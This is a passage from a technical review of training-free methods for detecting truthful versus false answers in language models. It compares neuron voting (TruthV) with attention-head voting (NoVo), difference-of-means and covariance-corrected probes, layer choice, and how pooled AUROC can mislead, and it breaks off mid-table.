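The lead over NoVo averages 6 to 10 points but varies by dataset and model. On the four main models, the argmax version leads by 9 to 22 points on QASC, 9 to 17 on CICERO v1 and 7 to 12 on HellaSwag. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it scores 6 points higher than NoVo with Gemma-2-2B and 3 points higher with Llama-3.2-3B, the same with Llama-2-7B-Chat, and about a point lower with Qwen3-4B. With Llama-2-13B-Chat, NoVo leads on TruthfulQA by 76.62% to 70.38%. The evidence for using neurons rather than heads therefore comes mainly from the reasoning datasets.

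Liu and colleagues write that TruthV beats the baselines on nine of the ten datasets, but this isn't true for every model. On CommonsenseQA 2.0, log-likelihood wins with three of the four main models. With Qwen3-4B, it scores 64.94%, against 60.72% for the better version of TruthV. With Llama-3.2-3B, NoVo narrowly wins on that dataset, and TruthV also loses to log-likelihood on QASC and PIQA and to NoVo on SWAG, a set of sentence completions. At least one baseline beats both versions of TruthV in eight of the 40 combinations of main model and dataset.

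Even so, TruthV overcomes much of NoVo's weakness on PIQA. NoVo lost to log-likelihood there with three of the four main models, while TruthV loses only with Llama-3.2-3B.

TruthV's leads are larger on Adversarial GLUE, a set of six language-understanding tasks with perturbed text. It averages 64 to 73% there, 14 to 17 points above NoVo. I put less weight on the comparison with log-likelihood, because on three of the tasks that baseline gets the same score with all four models (41.03% on QQP, 50.00% on QNLI and 43.21% on RTE).

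Identical scores from four different models suggest that it gave the same answer to nearly every item. The test sets are also tiny. QQP has 78 items, and each of the ten runs uses 30 of them for selection.

Liu and colleagues also tested TruthV on HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated and correct responses. They put a response in the prompt and offered "Yes" (correct) and "No" (hallucinated) as the two candidates. TruthV's accuracy averaged 66 to 81% over question answering, dialogue and summarisation, compared with 60 to 71% for NoVo. With Llama-3.2-3B, TruthV was 94% accurate on question answering but only 59% on summarisation, where guessing gives 50%.

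### Why the argmax and argmin versions agree

Liu and colleagues treat the close agreement between the two versions as evidence of stable, complementary patterns, but the sign symmetry is a simpler explanation. If the sign of a neuron's activation is arbitrary, and training starts from random weights that favour neither sign, then a trained model should contain about as many argmax neurons as argmin neurons, and the two kinds should be about equally good.

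They also observe that neurons with an argmax accuracy far below chance do well under argmin. On datasets with two options this must be true, since a neuron that is highest on the right answer 30% of the time is lowest on it the other 70%. With more options it is an empirical finding, because the right answer can be neither the highest nor the lowest.

On this view, a large gap between the argmax and argmin versions mostly indicates noise. On QASC, for example, Llama-3.2-3B scores 50.11% with argmax and 39.63% with argmin. A plausible cause is that selecting with 30 questions gave a poor set of neurons, since selecting with the full training set raised the argmax score to 71.60%.

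Pooling the votes of both versions gave slightly higher accuracy than either alone. Liu and colleagues infer that the two sets of neurons carry mostly overlapping information. This seems right, because if argmax and argmin neurons are the same kind of voter, pooling them only adds voters, which stops improving accuracy once their errors overlap.

### The share kept, and what "30 labels" means

Liu and colleagues varied the share of neurons kept from 0.01% to 1%, or from about 35 to about 3,500 neurons in Llama-2-7B. As the share increased, average accuracy rose quickly, peaked at a small share and then declined slightly. They suggest that keeping a very small share overfits the 30 questions, while keeping a large one includes irrelevant neurons. A very small share also leaves fewer votes to offset individual neurons' errors.

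The best share differed between models, so 0.1% is a compromise across the four main ones. Liu and colleagues appear to have chosen it on the evaluation data. They based the choice on curves averaged over all ten datasets. TruthfulQA has no training set, so its part of the average can only come from the questions that also produce the final result, and they set aside no separate questions for the other nine.

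Those evaluation sets contain more than 50,000 labelled questions, so finding the share took far more labels than the 30 used to choose the neurons. The instructions placed before each question are another inherited setting.

The resulting bias is probably small. A single number shared by 40 combinations of model and dataset can't be fitted closely to any of them, and accuracy falls only gently beyond the peak. The three larger models provide a check because they weren't used to choose the number. TruthV leads NoVo by 6.4 to 9.7 points on them, compared with 5.8 to 8.7 points on the four main models. Both groups were tested on the same ten datasets, but TruthV's lead also holds on Adversarial GLUE and HaluEval. Someone who applies TruthV to a new model may have a bigger problem, since 0.1% may not suit it and that is hard to check with only 30 labels.

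### Where the neurons lie

In all four main models, the most accurate neurons are mostly in the middle and final layers, and none are in the early layers. This is expected because the activations are read at the last token, and attention takes several layers to move information there from the rest of the text.

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, ranked neurons in another way and found a similar distribution. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the number of selected neurons begins to rise around the middle layers, and in Qwen2.5-7B the selected neurons are concentrated in the upper layers. But a probe doesn't necessarily need the late layers. In five of six combinations of model and dataset, a linear classifier on the selected neurons performed best when they restricted the selection to the first 50% or 75% of layers. They suggest that many highly ranked late neurons repeat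 information already available in earlier layers.

### What the value vectors promote

Multiplying a value vector $v_i$ by $E$, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token, gives $r = E v_i$, which lists how much the vector raises or lowers each token's score. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, applied this to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The top tokens of one value vector included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi". Graduate students looked for patterns in the top 30 tokens of each sampled vector and assigned 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors.

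Liu and colleagues inspected the top ten tokens of the most accurate neuron for each dataset and found no connection with truth. They also saw no clear clusters in a two-dimensional plot of the selected value vectors. They say that about half of the value vectors in Geva and colleagues' GPT-2 study matched no concept either, but that study counted tokens rather than vectors.

This negative result is less surprising than it looks, because the value vector determines only what a neuron writes, while the gate and up vectors determine when it is active. A neuron can therefore respond to true answers and write something unrelated to the word "true". At the end of an answer, for example, it might well affect the choice of the next sentence. The inspection also covers only the tokens that the neuron promotes when its activation is positive. When the activation is negative, the block subtracts the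 value vector, which promotes the tokens at the bottom of the list.

More generally, value vectors can be interpreted to some extent. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them with the features of sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to split activations into interpretable parts, and finds them nearly as interpretable. But TruthV's neurons were chosen only for their accuracy, and nobody can yet tell from their weights what they detect.

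### Content or surface form

The best neurons on QASC answer at least 35.1% of questions correctly over the full training set. Liu and colleagues calculate that a guesser would do that well on 1,000 eight-option questions with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁷⁶, so luck is a very unlikely explanation even with hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from. The calculation doesn't rule out surface cues, though. A neuron that responds to longer answers would also beat guessing if correct answers tend to be longer.

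To test for this, they replaced every noun in the questions and answers with the same placeholder, which removes most of the facts but keeps the grammar and length. They used the neurons already selected for Gemma-2-2B.

| Dataset | Guessing | Original text | Nouns removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QASC | 12.50% | 73.97% | 16.85% |
| PIQA | 50.00% | 79.92% | 57.83% |
| HellaSwag | 25.00% | 69.85% | 38.39% |
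| TruthfulQA | 25.00% | 69.40% | 55.08% |
| CICERO v2 | 25.00% | 77.87% | 63.65% |
| Average of all ten | 29.08% | 70.33% | 43.57% |

With the nouns removed, almost none of the advantage over guessing remains on QASC, so the neurons there depend on the content. On TruthfulQA and CICERO v2, about 70% of the advantage remains. Average accuracy is still 14 points above guessing, so Liu and colleagues' description of it as slightly above guessing fits QASC but not the whole table. Some of the remaining advantage may be legitimate, since verbs, adjectives and negations also carry meaning. It may also come from style, since correct answers in TruthfulQA are often cautious or negative, and removing the nouns doesn't change that.

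The drop on the other datasets doesn't show that the neurons track truth specifically, because removing nouns also destroys plausibility and familiar associations, and produces odd text unlike any used to select the neurons. As with NoVo, a better test would use answers that differ only in one fact.

### Heads and neurons compared

| In Llama-2-7B | Heads (NoVo) | Neurons (TruthV) |
|---|---|---|
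| Number available | 1,024 | about 352,000 |
| Reading | length of a 128-number vector | one signed number |
| Share kept | about 15%, plus ties | 0.1% |
| Voters | at least about 150 | about 350 |

A neuron is a finer unit than a head. A head's norm combines 128 numbers and discards their direction, while a neuron's activation measures a signed amount along one fixed vector. This is a likely reason for TruthV's lead, but the comparison changes both the type of block and the type of measurement. Voting with the individual entries of the head outputs (131,072 in Llama-2-7B) would help separate the two effects.

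With so many candidates, more neurons will also score well by luck. If every component guessed at random on 30 four-option questions, about 290 of the 352,000 neurons would get 16 or more right, compared with about one of the 1,024 heads. Those 290 neurons would nearly fill TruthV's quota. The vote can still work with many such neurons, because on new questions their votes scatter over the options, while the informative neurons tend to agree.

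The two methods differ little in the computing resources they need. Both run the model once per candidate answer, which computes the head outputs and activations anyway. Storing every activation for 30 four-option questions takes about 85 megabytes at 16 bits per number, compared with a quarter of a megabyte for the head norms. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so neither works on models available only through an interface that returns text.

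Combining the two methods, which read different blocks, gave lower accuracy than TruthV alone on Gemma-2-2B. Liu and colleagues scaled each method's scores for the candidates to add up to 1 and then summed them. Giving a weaker method equal weight can easily lower accuracy, but they also varied the weights on QASC and found no mixture that helped. They conclude that the signals may conflict. However, QASC is a hard test for a mixture because NoVo trails TruthV there by 22 points, its largest deficit on that model. The methods are closer on TruthfulQA, so tuning a mixture there would better test whether heads and neurons make different mistakes.

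*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) ranks attention heads by how well a measure of their attention patterns separates hallucinated from grounded examples in two small labelled sets. It keeps at most ten heads and averages their scores instead of taking a vote.

### Neuron methods since TruthV

Liu and colleagues have published their code, but work on neurons in 2026 has tended to keep the selection step and return to using a trained classifier. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) ranks neurons on medical questions and trains a probe on them, while *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examines neurons selected by a trained sparse regression.

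NeuroActiSep is the closest of these to TruthV, because its ranking involves no training. Derogar Odolou and colleagues score neuron $i$ by

$$R_i = \left|\,\overline{\delta}_i^{\,\text{false}} - \overline{\delta}_i^{\,\text{true}}\right| \lVert v_i \rVert_2$$

where $\delta_i$ is the activation minus the gate product $w_{\text{gate},i}^\top h$, and the bars denote averages over questions that the model goes on to answer falsely or truthfully. They read the neurons at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. At that point there are no candidates to compare, so TruthV's within-question vote isn't possible and the score has to rely on averages across questions.

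The ranking uses 8,000 labelled examples, and a classifier trained on additional labels then predicts truthfulness. A small neural network given the activations of about 4,000 selected neurons had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.84 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 0.70 to 0.77 on TruthfulQA. The same kind of network did about as well using the final layer's residual stream, with 0.82 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and 0.71 to 0.75 on TruthfulQA. The baselines didn't include TruthV, so these results don't replicate or contradict it.

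## Directions computed from the averages of true and false examples

NoVo and TruthV treat each head or neuron as a separate voter. A difference-of-means direction uses every entry of one activation vector together, usually the residual stream at one token after one layer. The builder averages this vector over the true examples and over the false ones, and subtracts:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

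The direction $\theta$ is the average activation of the true examples minus that of the false ones. A new example with activation $x$ gets the score $\theta^\top x$, which is higher the further $x$ extends in that direction. The usual threshold is the score of the midpoint between the two averages. Although $\theta$ has as many entries as the weight vector of a logistic regression, computing it from the averages takes only one subtraction.

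*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, on paired data, the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. If every question appears once with a true answer and once with a false one, $\theta$ is the average difference within pairs, and the topic of the question largely cancels out. The topic remains in the score of a new example, because $x$ contains it. TruthV avoids this problem by comparing activations only within one question.

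### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations have only two entries and the model represents truth along the first, so that going from false to true adds 2 to that entry. A second feature, such as how familiar the wording is, adds the same amount to both entries. There are three true and three false examples, and each group has one example with high familiarity, one with neutral and one with low.

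| Example | Activation | Score with (2, 0) | Score with (1, −1) | Score with (7, −6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, familiar | (4, 3) | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| True, neutral | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| True, unfamiliar | (−2, −3) | −4 | 1 | 4 |
| False, familiar | (2, 3) | 4 | −1 | −4 |
| False, neutral | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 | −7 |
| False, unfamiliar | (−4, −3) | −8 | −1 | −10 |

The true average is (1, 0) and the false average is (−1, 0), so $\theta = (2, 0)$. This is exactly the truth direction, because familiarity is equally common in both groups and cancels out. But with the threshold at 0, $\theta$ classifies only four of the six examples correctly, and its AUROC is 0.67, because the familiar false statement scores higher than two of the true ones.

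The direction (1, −1) separates the groups perfectly. It subtracts the second entry from the first, which removes familiarity. Logistic regression without a penalty on its weights converges to this direction, which is 45 degrees away from the direction along which the model represents truth.

### Why logistic regression tilts

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use a case like this to argue for the mean difference. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, logistic regression converges to the one with the widest margin. When another feature's direction isn't perpendicular to the truth direction, the direction that gives the widest margin usually tilts away from the truth direction. They suggest that such overlaps may be typical of large networks. They call a classifier based on $\theta$ a mass-mean probe.

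The mean difference also has a weakness, because other features cancel only if they are balanced between the classes. Without the unfamiliar true statement and the familiar false one, $\theta$ in the example becomes (5, 3), which is tilted about 31 degrees towards familiarity. A small support set can easily be unbalanced in this way, and the subtraction would not reveal it.

Marks and Tegmark's remedy was to combine statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" with their negations. The probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to a statement has a correlation with its truth of 0.85 in the original set and −0.63 in the negated set. If the two sets are the same size and each is balanced between true and false statements, the pooled $\theta$ is the average of their separate directions, so a feature that has opposite relations to truth in the two sets tends to cancel out.

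*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether wording alone could explain such results. A classifier trained only on the word patterns of the city statements and their negations had an accuracy of 0.50 on negated statements about Spanish words, while the published mass-mean probes scored 0.96 and 0.99. The probes therefore relied on something other than wording, at least for simple statements like these.

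### The covariance correction

When the new data come from the same source as the labelled data, Marks and Tegmark replace the score with

$$\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the examples after subtracting each one's class average. It records how much the entries vary within a class and how they vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class already differ a lot, such as familiarity above. One can also think of it as stretching the space until the spread within a class is equal in every direction, and then taking the plain mean difference.

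The corrected direction is the one used in linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds this direction if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and there is unlimited data. So the tilt of logistic regression is necessary for good classification when the other feature keeps varying in the same way. Marks and Tegmark use the plain $\theta$ for a new dataset, where the variation may be different.

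In the example, every entry of $\Sigma$ is 6, and the matrix has no inverse because the points of each class lie on a line. Real activations have the same problem whenever there are fewer examples than dimensions. The standard fix is to add a multiple of the identity matrix $I$, which gives the direction

$$(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\theta.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is proportional to (7, −6), the last column of the table. It classifies all six points correctly but still responds slightly to familiarity.

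Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, use $\lambda$ to control the strength of the correction. A very large value gives the plain mean difference, and smaller values correct it more. The right setting depends on the scale of the activations. The average within-class variance per activation dimension is about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so $\lambda = 1$ would almost eliminate the correction in the first model and apply it almost fully in the second. No setting requires an optimiser, but tuning $\lambda$ for accuracy uses labels.

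### The causal evidence of 2023

Marks and Tegmark also argued that the mean difference is closer to the direction the model uses. Their experiments are now mostly of historical interest, since they cover only Llama-2 models from 2023, but later work on truth directions builds on them.

To find where the model holds the relevant information, Marks and Tegmark ran it on a true statement about Toronto and on the same statement with Toronto changed to Chicago, which made it false. They copied the residual stream from the first run into the second, one token and layer at a time, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One influential group of positions lay over the last word of the statement and the full stop, and they took the activations for their probes from there. This fits the later finding that NoVo depends heavily on the full stop.

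They then added each probe's direction at those positions while the model classified false statements about Spanish words. A score of 0 means the addition had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled the false statements true with the same confidence as it did true statements.

| Direction computed from | Model | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | Llama-2-13B | 0.13 | 0.77 |
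| City statements and negations | Llama-2-13B | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| City statements | Llama-2-70B | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| City statements and negations | Llama-2-70B | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Llama-2-13B | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Llama-2-70B | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The mean difference had a much larger effect than logistic regression in the 13-billion-parameter model. Its lead was smaller in the larger model, and logistic regression did slightly better there at making true statements look false with both sets of city statements.

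The last two rows weaken the claim that a strong effect identifies a truth direction. Their directions come from nonfactual text that ends in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, so the labels don't depend on truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that these directions worked because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish test statements.

The comparison also isn't quite fair to logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would raise the average false statement to the score of the average true one, so the further a direction tilts away from the mean difference, the shorter the added vector. In the two-dimensional example, its length is 2 for $\theta$ but only 1.41 for (1, −1). Some of the mean difference's advantage may therefore come from adding a longer vector.

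Sadeghi and Becker controlled for this by comparing directions at equal side effects, measured by how much the model's predictions changed on neutral sentences. They tested three newer models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for changing the model's behaviour was still closer to the plain mean difference than the best direction for detection was. This supports Marks and Tegmark's preference where the aim is to change what a model does, but the corrected directions were better for detection, which is all a truth probe has to do.

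### Cosines to two averages

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, test a close relative of the mean difference. Their probe asks which class average the new activation is more closely aligned with:

$$\text{score}(x) = \cos(x, \mu_{\text{true}}) - \cos(x, \mu_{\text{false}}).$$

They describe this as a difference of similarities rather than a projection, but the two are closely related. Written out, the score is

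$$\frac{1}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{true}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{true}}\rVert} - \frac{\mu_{\text{false}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{false}}\rVert}\right)^{\!\top} x,$$

so it projects $x$ on the difference between the two averages after scaling each to length 1, and then divides by the length of $x$. When the averages have the same length, as in the example, the verdict at a threshold of 0 is the same as with $\theta$. The ranking can change, though. The neutral true statement now scores 2 and the familiar one only 1.6, because the division removes the advantage of a long vector. Cosines also depend on where the origin is. Adding a constant vector to every activation changes them, but it leaves the ranking by $\theta^\top x$ as it was.

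Tyagi and Heimersheim used the probe to detect spam and dishonest answers, but did not test it on factual truth. When they added spam emails written by GPT-4o-mini to a few real ones, the cosine probe got significantly worse as the share of synthetic emails grew. They attribute this to many similar examples pulling the average towards themselves. The plain mean difference should have the same weakness, since ten near-copies move an average as far as ten independent examples.

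### The standardised mean difference

Averages can also provide a score for choosing or weighting separate components. If $\mu^1$ and $\mu^0$ are a component's average readings on the two classes and $\sigma$ is the spread of its readings, the score is

$$w = \frac{|\mu^1 - \mu^0|}{\sigma}.$$

This is the absolute value of Cohen's $d$. Dividing by $\sigma$ matters because components have different scales. A component that averages 12 on true examples and 10 on false ones, with $\sigma = 8$, has a larger raw gap than one that averages 1.5 and 1.0, with $\sigma = 0.25$. But the first has $w = 0.25$ and the second has $w = 2$. If the readings were normally distributed, the AUROCs would be about 0.57 and 0.92.

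This score produces fewer ties than the accuracy count used by NoVo and TruthV, because it can take any positive value. But it averages across questions, so shifts between questions affect it, a problem TruthV avoids.

In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) weight attention heads in this way. They measure how much each head attends to a source document while a small model processes an answer based on that document. They then add up the weighted measurements to get one score per answer. Computing this score needs no optimiser, but their full detector is a classifier trained on eighteen kinds of feature.

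On seven models, the weighted sum had an AUROC 0.43 to 0.52 higher than the plain average over heads. These gains are too large to come from better weights alone. The largest was on Pythia-1.4B, where the full classifier had an AUROC of about 0.82 on the test set. If the weighted sum did no better than that, the plain average had an AUROC of 0.30 or less. It would then have ranked true and false examples in the wrong order more often than not, and reversing its sign would have given 0.70 or more. The method chooses a sign for the whole sum, which probably accounts for most of the gain. As described, the method doesn't choose a sign for each head, so two heads that respond to truth in opposite ways would partly cancel, whereas NoVo would use both.

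### What is lost by not training

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how much of a trained probe's performance the mean difference recovers. They used three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three datasets: 4,135 examples from TruthfulQA, 20,000 from the dialogue part of HaluEval, and 5,848 from FaithDial, another dialogue benchmark. The models were given factual and hallucinated responses from the datasets, and the probes used the activations at the last token. Lee and colleagues computed each direction on four fifths of a dataset and tested it on the rest. The figures below are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

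| Method | Uses an optimiser | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Projection on the mean difference | no | 0.834 |
| Shrinkage discriminant analysis | no | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | yes | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, penalty on large weights | yes | 0.952 |

The plain projection puts about one in six pairs of factual and hallucinated examples in the wrong order, compared with about one in 21 for the best logistic regression. The gap appeared in all nine combinations and ranged from 0.09 to 0.16.

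Shrinkage discriminant analysis applies the covariance correction but, as a safeguard, blends the estimated $\Sigma$ with a multiple of the identity matrix in proportions set by a formula. It closes 73% of the gap between the plain projection and the best logistic regression without using an optimiser, so most of the gap comes from ignoring the covariance rather than from not training. Lee and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap of 0.032 may reflect classes that aren't normally distributed, or a useful side effect of logistic regression's penalty. The penalty seems important, because without it logistic regression is barely ahead of the training-free method.

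Each direction in these results came from about 3,300 to 16,000 labelled examples, far more than NoVo or TruthV use. A covariance matrix in 4,000 dimensions has about 8 million distinct entries, so the correction's success here is little evidence of how well it would work with 30 questions. Even the plain averages are much less precise with so few.

The loss from using the plain direction isn't always this large. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) found that a mean difference computed from 400 medical facts, each with a correct and a wrong answer, matched penalised logistic regression on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompt asked the model whether the answer was medically correct, which may have made the difference between the classes clearer than when a model only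 reads a response.

The mean difference can also be more stable than the weights of a logistic regression. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) computed directions separately on two halves of the data. In one English test, the two mean differences had an agreement of 0.858, compared with 0.516 for the two sets of regression weights. According to the paper, this ranking may depend on the layer and on the strength of the regression penalty. Agreement doesn't show that a direction is right, since both halves can contain the same imbalance.

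Lee and colleagues found that AUROC fell to 0.499 once they removed the mean-difference direction from the activations, and they conclude that the direction is necessary for detection. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a linear probe would fail this way on almost any dataset. Removing the direction makes the two class averages equal, and a theorem by Belrose and colleagues, which Marks and Tegmark reproduce, implies that the best linear predictor is then a constant.

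Similarly, in the two-dimensional example, removing the first entry leaves both classes with the values 3, 0 and −3, so the second entry alone can't distinguish them. But the probe needed the second entry to subtract familiarity and separate the classes perfectly. A large part of the useful information could therefore lie outside $\theta$ despite the figure of 0.499, and the gap between 0.834 and 0.952 indicates that some of it does.

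There is better evidence that the directions don't just measure length. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61, and removing its influence changed the probes' results by at most 0.003. But the directions may only work on supplied text. In a small pilot on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues applied a direction computed from supplied TruthfulQA answers to answers the model wrote itself, and the AUROC was 0.477.

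### Choosing the layer

All the figures in Lee and colleagues' comparison are for the layer that worked best with logistic regression. Every layer has its own $\theta$, so choosing the best layer requires labels, even if computing each $\theta$ involves no training. Chance inflates the best score much less when choosing among 32 layers than among 352,000 neurons, but the score is still too high if the same examples were used to choose the layer and to test it.

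Lee and colleagues compared several rules for choosing layers, using penalised logistic regression as the probe:

| Rule | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five layers chosen by cross-validation, predictions averaged | 0.954 |
| Best single layer, chosen afterwards | 0.952 |
| Five layers with the largest Cohen's $d$ | 0.943 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Layer a quarter of the way up | 0.910 |

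Lee and colleagues cross-validated by repeatedly holding out part of the training data to score the layers, so the test data played no role. The middle layer can be chosen without labels and scored only 0.011 below the best one. Choosing layers by Cohen's $d$ took thousands of labels and did hardly better. They report that it picked scattered layers instead of the block of neighbouring layers where the probes worked best. A poor fixed rule can do much worse, however. On TruthfulQA, the layer a quarter of the way up the model had an AUROC of only 0.855, against 0.940 for the best layer.

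Sadeghi and Becker fixed their layer in advance, at about 44% of each model's depth. In a later check of ten depths, this layer's AUROC was within 0.004 of the best on average. Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer on the same held-out facts they used for their results, but the bias is probably small because typically eight layers were statistically close to the best. A layer near the middle therefore seems a safe choice when many labels are available.

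The best layer may also depend on the type of probe. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies conflicting instructions rather than truth, uses layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B for the plain mean difference, layer 20 for logistic regression and layer 26 for the covariance-corrected direction. If the best layer for truth probes varies in a similar way, choosing the layer with logistic regression, as Lee and colleagues did, may slightly understate how well the plain mean difference can perform.

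### How a truth direction can arise

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose a reason why a model trained only to predict text might separate true from false statements along a direction. They suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that encodes whether the text so far is true can better predict what follows.

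In one experiment, a one-layer transformer was trained on sequences that contained two subjects, each followed by an attribute. Either both attributes were correct or both were random. The model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, but a linear classifier could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500. At about the same time, the model began to lower its confidence in the second subject's correct attribute when the first attribute was false.

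Their mathematical analysis of a simplified version may also bear on NoVo. In that version, the attention head's contribution partly cancels when subject and attribute match, so the resulting vector is shorter for true sequences than for false ones. The model's normalisation step then turns the difference in length into a difference in direction. This is one possible reason why the length of a head's output could carry information about truth, and why many of NoVo's voters have their lowest norm on the correct answer, though nobody has shown that heads in real models work this way.

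The evidence from real text and models is limited. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. However, that label marks events that the article presents as not having happened, and correctly reporting that an event did not happen is not a false statement. Llama-3-8B behaved as the hypothesis predicts. After two false sentences, the probability it assigned to the correct completion of a third sentence was about a fifth of what it was after two true sentences. Adding a multiple of $\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$ to its activations tended to raise that probability.

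Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one way a truth direction can arise, and probably not the only one. In their experiments, "true" means the attribute that most often follows a subject in the training data. A direction that arose this way would separate statements by whether they agree with the training text, so it could classify a sufficiently common misconception as true.

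## Judging one answer instead of comparing several

NoVo and TruthV choose between several candidate answers to the same question. Someone checking a model's reply usually has only that reply and needs to know whether it is true. Judging a single reply is harder, and good results on multiple-choice questions don't show that a method can do it.

### Why a perfect ranking can give poor verdicts

In *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Value Vectors in LLMs* (2025), an earlier version of the TruthV paper, Liu, Huang and colleagues examined whether a fixed threshold on one neuron's activation could separate true answers from false ones. They used PIQA, where every question has one true and one false answer. In each model, they took the neuron with the highest accuracy on the training questions and plotted its activations on those same questions. Even for these neurons, the activations on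 true and false answers largely overlapped. They infer that the question sets the range of the activation and the answer only shifts it within that range.

Suppose a neuron gives these readings:

| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Question 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The neuron's reading is higher for the true answer on both questions. But a threshold of 2.0 rejects the true answer to question 2, a threshold of 0.5 accepts the false answer to question 1, and a threshold of 1.0 does both. No threshold classifies more than three of the four answers correctly, because the false answer to question 1 has a higher reading than the true answer to question 2.

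A simple model shows how quickly the problem grows. Let the reading be

$$r = b_q + \delta t + \varepsilon$$

where $b_q$ is the baseline for question $q$, $t$ is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, $\delta$ is the shift that truth causes, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Comparing two answers to one question cancels $b_q$, but a threshold has to cope with it. The figures below assume normal distributions, as many true answers as false ones, $\delta = 1$ and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

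| Standard deviation of $b_q$ | Accuracy at choosing between two answers | AUROC over all answers | Accuracy with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 0.92 | 84% |
| 1 | 92% | 0.74 | 67% |
| 2 | 92% | 0.63 | 60% |
| 4 | 92% | 0.57 | 55% |

Judging one answer is less accurate even when every question has the same baseline, because a comparison draws on two readings instead of one.

Liu and colleagues' plots don't show how much of the overlap comes from $b_q$, since a neuron that sometimes ranks the wrong answer first would produce some overlap anyway. Their finding also concerns only single neurons, whereas a weighted combination can cancel much of the baseline, as the direction (1, −1) cancelled familiarity in the earlier two-dimensional example.

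### What a pooled AUROC can hide

AUROC over a whole dataset mixes the two tasks. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates them by dividing the pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer into pairs from the same question and pairs from different questions:

$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda A_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)A_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs that come from the same question, and each $A$ is the AUROC over one kind of pair. In the four-reading example, $\lambda$ is 0.5, $A_{\text{within}}$ is 1 and $A_{\text{between}}$ is 0.5, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75. With one true and one false answer to each of $n$ questions, $\lambda$ is $1/n$. For 500 questions that is 0.2%, so the pooled AUROC hardly depends on how well the score ranks answers to the same question.

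The pooled figure can also be misleadingly high. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are correct, and all ten get a score of 1. One answer to the second is correct, and all ten get a score of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, although the score can't be used to tell correct answers from incorrect ones to the same question.

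Something similar happens with real probes. Bulut reconstructed a published type of probe that uses the first few tokens of a maths solution to predict whether it will be correct. At the fourth token, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its AUROC among attempts at the same problem was 0.496. The probe was evidently picking out easy problems. That may help someone decide which replies to trust, but it isn't evidence that the probe detects an error in a particular reply.

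Zhou and colleagues found a milder version of this when measuring certainty from a model's output probabilities. Across five models and four measures of certainty, the scores were always better at identifying questions the model tended to get right than at identifying the right answer among several answers to the same question.

### Turning the judgement back into a comparison

One remedy is to have the model produce several answers and rank them. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* with a logistic-regression probe on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 hard factual questions, such as who a person is married to or which company made a product.

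| Answer chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
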